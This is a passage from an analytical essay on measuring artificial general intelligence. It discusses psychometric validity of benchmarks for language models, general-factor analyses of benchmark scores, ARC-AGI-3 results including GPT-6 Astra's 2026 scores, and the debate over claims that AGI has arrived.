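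Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with invented profiles, not those of real systems. They also announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, because good tests of these abilities were scarce.

### Half of the sample

People can still draw a single conclusion from ten separate results. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system matches may differ from one faculty to the next.

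If a system outperforms exactly half of the people on each faculty, and people's scores on the ten faculties are unrelated, it outperforms only (½)¹⁰ of them, or about one in 1,000, on all ten. It would outperform half of them on all ten only if the same people scored below the median on every faculty. The real proportion is somewhere in between, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If "half of the sample" is taken to mean the same people on every faculty, the claim therefore depends on each person having much the same rank on all ten, as they would if a single ability determined their scores.

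The claim about a system at the 99th percentile is safer. If no more than 1% of people in the sample beat the system on each faculty, no more than 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore does at least as well as 90% or more of the sample on all ten faculties, however the faculties are related.

Burnell and colleagues mostly stay neutral about how a system does its tasks. For example, they avoid separating short-term from long-term memory because those mechanisms may be specific to brains. But they also write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. If two systems gave the same correct answers, one by reasoning and the other by matching patterns, an evaluator who stayed neutral about how they did it would have to give both the same score.

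### The same test in people and machines

Calling a result "reasoning at the 80th percentile" assumes that the tasks measure reasoning in machines as well as in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not indicate death as it would in a person.

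The property they look for is measurement invariance. A test has it if people and machines with the same level of an ability have the same chance of getting each score. A simple model is

X = α + λξ + ε,

where X is the score on a question or test, ξ is the hidden ability, ε is random error, α is the score that someone would get with an ability of zero, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If α or λ differs between people and machines, equal scores no longer indicate equal ability. Suppose α and λ are both 10 for people, while for language models α is 60, perhaps because they saw similar questions in training, and λ is 5. A person and a model who both score 80 then have abilities of 7 and 4.

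Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers compare the patterns of answers. The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 language models and 29 psychological questionnaires, in which the models tended to agree with both kinds of statement. The correlation between scores on statements worded in opposite directions ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

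*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases higher scores were associated with the opposite behaviour.

There is some evidence on the other side. *MindShift* (2025) concludes that a well-known personality inventory is valid for language models, partly because prompts designed to push a trait up or down changed the scores as expected. The inventory therefore detects changes in how a model presents itself, but an actor playing an anxious character would produce the same change in scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues more convincingly that a questionnaire may fail because it is the wrong method, not because the model lacks the trait. When researchers analysed values in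 models' free writing instead, they largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in people. Strict invariance is also a high standard, and *GYROval* notes that a widely used survey of human values does not meet it across countries.

None of this transfers directly to tests of ability, because a habit of agreeing doesn't help a model solve an equation. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes, is more relevant to the AGI Score. Khoja and Hiscott report that models do worse than most people when given the images, but that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given descriptions of the same puzzles. Adults with normal sight can see the shapes easily, so differences in their scores mainly reflect reasoning, while a low score for these models may mostly reflect poor vision. The descriptions may also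 make the puzzles easier, since whoever wrote them had to decide which features to mention.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) found a similar split with an adapted version of a standard adult IQ test. The 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9% of people, and 81 for perceptual reasoning, around the bottom tenth. The other models were in the bottom 1% for perceptual reasoning. Averaging such scores into a single IQ would give a number near the human average, even though hardly any human has scores this uneven.

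Comparing one model with another raises the same difficulty. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular exam for language models, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. A developer could raise a model's overall score by training it on law, but it would be absurd to say that this had made the model more generally intelligent.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop new tests for traits that matter in AI systems, instead of borrowing tests made for humans. They say the field must first decide what counts as a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Olawale Salaudeen, who co-wrote their paper, is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, so the two projects can evidently be reconciled. But tests designed only for machines could not establish whether a machine is at human level. That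 comparison requires tasks that people can do too, and a conclusion about ability also requires evidence that the tasks measure the same ability in people and machines.

### One general ability or a list of ten

The AGI Score doesn't require a single general ability to exist, even though CHC theory has a general factor at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally to reward breadth. If they were trying to measure the general factor, they would have reason to give more weight to the abilities most closely related to it. Their total is an index, like socioeconomic status, and someone who believed that people had ten unrelated abilities could calculate it the same way.

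The AGI Score depends on the ten abilities, and the narrower ones within them, existing in machines in roughly the form they take in people. A failure of measurement invariance would therefore weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusions even if every answer were marked correctly. Burnell and colleagues' conclusions depend less on this assumption. If their tasks turned out not to isolate attention or reasoning in machines, they would have to rename some of the results, but a system would still have outperformed a certain percentage of adults on those tasks.

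Fourati's formula can be used without a theory of abilities, and Fourati also applies it to 17 assorted benchmarks, including tests of coding and chart reading. But the formula relies on a judgement that an intelligent system has no serious gaps, and the blind barrister is a reason to doubt that.

Gopnik could therefore accept a ten-part profile without accepting general intelligence. The profile might even suit her view, since it could show one ability falling as another rises. She would have more reason to object if someone used it to predict how a system would do at everything else. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A system might score above the median on memory, planning and social cognition and still organise a wedding badly, either because the job needs something that is not on the list or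 because the system can't use its abilities together as people do.

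## Whether scores that rise together show one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the best evidence that benchmarks measure one real thing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

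A single ability that affects all the scores would explain why they rise together. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such an ability explains the same pattern in human test scores.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a mark in English, for example, has three parts: a general factor, later called g, that affects every subject, a specific factor that affects only English, and random error. In this model, the specific factors are unrelated, so g is the only reason that marks in English and mathematics rise together.

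Spearman's theory predicts that, among pupils with the same g, those who are better at English will be no better or worse at mathematics than the others. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this was roughly true of Spearman's own data but not of larger collections of tests. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors beneath g, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

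*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a statistical pattern, the dimension that best summarises a set of positively correlated scores. Psychological g, which critics dispute, is a capacity that causes the pattern.

### Extracting the first component

Principal component analysis is a common way to find such a dimension. Suppose a researcher has many models' scores on five benchmarks. The researcher first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance, a measure of spread, of 1, which makes the total variance 5. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that has the largest variance across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. This weighted sum is the first component, and its variance divided by 5 is its share of the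 total variance.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are all equal, at 1/√5. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20r, because each benchmark contributes 1 and each of the ten pairs contributes 2r. Equal weights of 1/√5 divide this by 5, which gives 1 + 4r, so the share is

(1 + 4r) / 5.

With five benchmarks, the largest component would account for 20% of the variance in scores if the benchmarks were unrelated, and 60% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. This share mostly reflects the average correlation, so finding that one component accounts for most of the variance adds little to finding that the benchmarks are strongly correlated.

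Shalizi points out that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, there is a leading factor to which every test contributes. He generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, and one factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, about as much as g does in people. In data on car models, he also found a leading factor that roughly corresponds to size. It correlates with weight, length, horsepower and price, but nobody thinks it is a hidden property that makes cars heavy and expensive.

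### General factors in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public collection and removed those too similar to others, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

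That 66% comes from a statistical model with a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading, so it can't be compared directly with results from principal component analysis. If twelve tests all correlated with one another at 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but a model with those four did not give a usable solution.

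They mention several reasons why the factor might be stronger in language models than in people. Models don't get tired or anxious, and some of the tests had thousands of questions, so chance affected the scores less. The tests were also more alike than those in a good set of human tests, with none for spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. This similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even verbal tests correlate with one another at only about 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

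Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and say it is unclear whether it represents intelligence or achievement. Achievement here means what a system has learned to do, rather than how well it handles something new. If some students memorised the answers to past exams in every subject, they would outscore the others in every subject, and the marks would produce a general factor too. Krakauer says Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor is achievement, which is a stronger claim than they made.

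Other researchers have also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a leaderboard with six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and chose one with a strong general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

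Some analyses have found several factors instead. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three in a sample of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and recommended describing models by a few skills rather than a single total. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, which would have to cover most aspects of intelligence for the factors to be reliable.

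A narrow set of tests can also produce a strong factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A larger share of the variance does not mean a more general ability, because then these tasks would be better evidence of general intelligence than a mixture of mathematics, science and programming.

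A test that looks central to intelligence can also be unrelated to the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the picture version of Raven's matrices, and their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. This is surprising because psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best tests of reasoning in people. However, the study tested only ten models, and the low correlation may reflect differences in how well the models process images.

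### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Most of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

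He then left out the science benchmark and analysed models from four periods separately:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the share peaked while every laboratory was relying on larger models and more data, so models differed mainly in scale. The share fell when laboratories began to specialise, and especially after they released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

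The 64% is weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. To see what chance alone would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models, the shuffled scores still gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20, and with four models this would happen more often. The 64% therefore does not show that the general factor weakened, or even that these four models had one. Krakauer says the data are too few to confirm a second factor. When he adds models one at a time in order of release and keeps the old ones in, the first component's share on these four benchmarks stays above 90%.

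He has better evidence from the five main benchmarks. There the share fell from 92% for the seven models in the period to March 2024 to 77% for the seven in the months to September 2024. But the share might have fallen even if laboratories had not specialised. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and largely due to chance, which lowers the benchmark's correlations with others.

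Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then became negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, which he takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, removing the component would produce most of this pattern by arithmetic alone. The component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weights, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If five sets of numbers always add up to zero and have the same spread, their average correlation is exactly −0.25.

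Individual pairs of benchmarks may still be informative. After he removed the component, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of +0.59, so models that were unusually good at one for their overall level tended to be unusually good at the other.

### A hundred unrelated skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent much of his career arguing that Spearman's evidence did not establish a general ability. In the 1910s he used dice to show that scores could have the same pattern of correlations without one.

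A version of his argument for AI starts with 100 skills, such as carrying digits in a sum or noticing sarcasm. The skills are unrelated, so a model that is good at one is no more likely than other models to be good at another. Each test uses 50 of them, drawn at random, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 50.

Each skill in one test has a 50% chance of also being in another, so two tests share 25 skills on average. Those 25 are half of what goes into each score, which gives an expected correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. If tests use different proportions of the skills, p₁ and p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂), according to Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*. The formula for five tests then gives the first component's share:

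| Skills in each test, out of 100 | Expected correlation | First component's share for five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 88 | 0.88 | 90% |

With 87 skills per test, the share is also about 90%. So Krakauer's result for his five main benchmarks is what we would expect if models had 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark used 87 or 88 of them.

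Shalizi tried a similar example on a larger scale, with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that more than one was needed. The 48% was high by chance. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%, which would still look like a general factor.

Tredoux argues that Thomson put general ability into his example without admitting it, because skills that can each contribute to any test amount to general ability cut into pieces, or "a gaggle of little gs". This is a good reply when each test uses a high proportion of the skills. If each test uses 88 of the 100 skills, improving any one skill will help with most tests, and a system with all 100 would be general in an ordinary sense.

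But the two accounts still differ about what happens when a developer changes a system. If Thomson is right, the developer could improve one skill without changing the other 99, and a model with an excellent average could completely lack a skill that some job requires. Under Spearman's account, raising g would improve every test score that depends on it. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two accounts of human intelligence, calls them "statistically indistinguishable", even though they describe the brain very differently.

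Critics can also fairly complain that Thomson's skills are unrealistic. Shalizi doesn't offer them as a serious theory of thought, and he admits that they fit a single factor too neatly, since his simulated tests passed a statistical check that real intelligence tests fail. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *g, a statistical myth*, says that his argument would be more compelling with a credible theory that fits the data without anything like g. Such a theory would help to prove that g does not exist, but Thomson's example is meant only to show that strong correlations and a large first component are not enough to prove that it does.

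### Other reasons for models to rise together

If a researcher tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the scores will all be correlated because older children do better at all three. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, but studies of AI often combine models released years apart. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

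Release date explains some, but not all, of the correlation between benchmark scores. Krakauer found that it accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of his main benchmarks. After he subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive.

Model size may also cause scores to rise together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it learns in training. Hardy and colleagues also found that larger models scored higher on the general factor. A larger model might have more of a single ability, or it might just have room for more separate skills.

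Models also learn from much of the same text. Someone who reads more of an encyclopedia will learn more law, chemistry and history, because the same books cover all three. Similarly, a model that has learned more from the internet may improve in many subjects at once, even if knowing one doesn't help it with another.

Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. A laboratory with enough money can collect training material for all of them, while a smaller laboratory may manage only a few. Scores on different benchmarks would then be correlated because laboratories' budgets differ. Krakauer points out that human intelligence testing has no equivalent.

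Hardy and colleagues warn that 4,000 leaderboard entries do not provide 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because some models are near-copies of others. But Ilić and Gignac's results barely changed when they used stricter rules for removing similar models and repeated their analysis with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which makes near-copies less of a concern.

These explanations also mean that abilities can conflict, as Gopnik argues, even when scores rise together. Households that spend more on cars also tend to spend more on holidays, because some households have more money, but each household still has to choose how to divide what it has. Similarly, a laboratory with more computing power can improve its models at everything and still face a trade-off between abilities. Hardy and colleagues found possible signs of such a trade-off after they allowed for model size and the general factor.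 Several training practices associated with better instruction-following were also associated with worse results on a test of loosely structured reasoning.

### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of "general capability". In its analysis of the data behind the index, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance. A second component, much weaker and only borderline significant, separates models that are good at using computers to carry out tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

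The analysis describes two worlds that could produce scores that rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs models' performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve, and developers pay for that work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

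Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improvements in one field carried over to all the others. But Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might buy this material and still get large improvements in other fields.

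Experiments could distinguish these possibilities better than more correlations could. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on contract law, and test both on unrelated tasks such as planning a wedding. If training on many different subjects kept improving scores on unrelated tasks, a shared ability would be a much more plausible explanation. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on.

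Without such evidence, a general factor supports the use of a total score but not a claim about what causes it. If models' scores on 11 benchmarks are closely related to their scores on a twelfth, someone can estimate a similar model's missing score from its other results. Psychometric g requires only that scores be related in this way. Borsboom's condition for a valid test is stronger because it requires an attribute that exists and causes the differences in scores.

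A general factor also does not show whether any model is at human level. The models that Ilić and Gignac studied averaged 18% on grade-school word problems, yet they had a stronger general factor than people do. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations itself, at any level of performance, so AGI could exist among models that do badly on every test.

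A general factor describes differences within a group, not something inside each member. Ten identical copies of a highly capable system would produce no general factor, because their scores would not differ. Adding ten weak models from 2019 would produce a strong one, even though the capable system had not changed.

Even if machines do have a general ability, it might not be the one people have. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. The paper tries four scales instead. A model could therefore rank highest on a scale for machines and still fail at things almost any adult can do.

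Someone who denies that general intelligence exists can accept these correlations but still has to explain why they are so strong. Model size, shared training data and deliberate investment are plausible explanations, but none of these studies shows how much of the correlation would remain without them.

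## From a high score to the claim that AGI exists

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it highlighted the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to EconoTimes (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and a system gets full marks if it finishes them all at least as efficiently as people do. Within days, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI was here. Whether the score supports their claim depends on what the games measure and on what other than AGI could have produced the score.

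### Skill and learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that tests of skill cannot measure intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 80% on a Portuguese exam, but Ana has studied for two months and Ben for ten years. They are equally good at Portuguese, but Ana seems better at learning languages. Chollet defines intelligence as this ability to learn, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, one system is more intelligent than another if it can learn to do more, over a range of tasks, from the same amount of prior knowledge and practice.

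Chollet's definition explains why being good at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, presumably with abilities that would have let them learn many other things. A chess program may play well because programmers supplied the method. Chollet concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks. Critics say "that's not thinking" whenever a machine masters something, and he thinks they are often right, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who built the machine.

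Chollet's definition does not require a single capacity. An evaluator could measure how quickly a system learns each of 100 games and report the average, even if the system learned card games quickly and mazes slowly for unrelated reasons. But Chollet also says his puzzles can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning an ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. On Borsboom's conditions, they can do this only if such an intelligence exists and affects the scores.

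### From puzzles to games

The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, uses coloured grids. The test taker sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The puzzles rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical, so that nobody starts with much of an advantage. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but used harder rules, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

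Both tests turned out to be vulnerable to practice. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on them, millions of times. The hidden test puzzles will then resemble something the model has already practised. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the same pairing of numbers and colours as ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

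ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. It made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If people need h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, its score for that level is (h/a)², up to a cap. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more toward the total. Very different results can produce the same total. A system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than people would score 63%, and so would one that matched people on levels worth 63% of the marks and failed the rest.

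Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively. If ten people each tried the same ten games and two people finished each game, the average person would finish two. Six or more people finished many of the real games, so the true average is higher. Even so, a system that finishes every game has probably done better than the typical participant. The baseline for actions also comes only from people who finished the level, which makes it harder to beat.

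The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the new game, so it leaves out what happens before and between them. Chollet's definition, by contrast, takes into account everything a system already knew and had practised. A system trained on a million similar games might need few actions for the same reason that Ben could pick up Spanish quickly after ten years of Portuguese. Keeping the games secret and unusual limits this advantage but doesn't measure it.

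### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup called a provider adapter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in the standard setup. With the provider adapter, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

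The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. This is only partly fair, because the harness supplies memory but no advice about the games. The human participants could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so in that respect the harness brings the test closer to the conditions under which people played. By contrast, a harness that Duke University researchers built with a few public games in mind raised an older Claude model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

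The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. With the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. This suggests that Astra did worse with the standard setup mostly because it lost its earlier reasoning, not because it couldn't work out the games.

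In one run with the adapter, on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. Astra has overtaken people by ARC Prize's measure of efficiency, but it still costs more. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while each attempt by a human participant cost about $13 before bonuses.

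Other models soon caught up. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The benchmark was saturated about eight months after its release, meaning that leading systems scored too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

It is less clear which ability the games test. The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception determines the scores. Its agent finished 143 of 183 levels in the public games, typically using about 77% as many actions as people on those levels. ARC Prize similarly found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The hard part may therefore be understanding the game. But a model that had been scoring zero got a high score with the Duke harness, without any change to how the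 game presented its grids, so perception cannot have been the only obstacle.

### The claims of September 2026

TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang's post three days after the release was his second announcement of AGI that year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

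ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had called its data on human players the "receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. A gap between people and machines can be evidence against AGI even if closing it isn't proof, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails to learn one game humans can learn doesn't meet that definition, but a system that learns 55 games may still be unable to learn something else. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra succeeded.

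However, a series of tests like this has no natural end. The foundation describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target and plans a new benchmark each time models master the last one. It can keep finding things that AI cannot do, and unless it says what would count as AGI, no result will lead it to conclude that AGI exists. Chollet has nevertheless brought his forecast for AGI forward, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

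*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's conversation test to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It says no test for AGI is generally accepted, and some of its entries rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalized and checked the proof. This is evidence about what OpenAI's systems can do, but it does not show that Astra could have found the proof.

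Astra's overall ranking also differed between indexes. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index but scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. So Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even in the standard setup, but no higher on a broad index of other tests. If success at everything depended on one capacity, such a large improvement should have shown up in both. The index may contain few tasks that require whatever ability Astra gained, but then that ability is less general than the name ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

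### Judging machines as we judge people

Brockman and Huang did not argue from any definition, but four academics at the University of California San Diego had already made a detailed case. In a Nature comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. They argue that no single test is decisive, but that the evidence accumulates until general intelligence becomes the best explanation.

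Johnson, who described the article for the university, says that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time, more often than the actual humans did. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which almost no one achieves. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

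They also reject several supposed requirements for intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move, so intelligence doesn't depend on physical ability. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, so intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals. And a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year, so slow learning isn't a sign of lower intelligence.

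The last example contradicts Chollet, who equates intelligence with efficient learning. But it shows only that the two masters are equally good at chess, which Chollet would accept. If both took up Go, most people would expect the one who had learned chess in a year to improve faster.

Chen and colleagues openly assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the view that nobody has it "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That disconnection may be a good reason to leave the view out of a short article, but it isn't evidence against the view.

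Their main conclusion about large language models (LLMs) is more cautious than their headline. They write that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too". Gopnik could accept this, since if nobody has general intelligence, people and machines are equal in having none. She could not accept their further statement that current LLMs are AGI. The claim that AGI exists therefore depends on the assumption that general intelligence exists, but the comparison between people and machines does not.

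### Replies to Chen and colleagues

The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* makes an objection close to Gopnik's. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues start from a definition based on the cognitive tasks humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that need a body. Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, doubted that Turing would have shared Chen and colleagues' assumption, since his famous paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence".

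Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but thinks we should also use everything else we know. Someone who sees an apple in a shop can reasonably assume that it grew on a tree, unless they know that the shop also sells convincing fakes. Likewise, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a system that a large team built to produce them. Maudlin's extreme case is a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible input. It would give good answers without any intelligence, although he acknowledges that it might have to be larger than the visible universe.

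Nature also published a reply by Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that language models statistically predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

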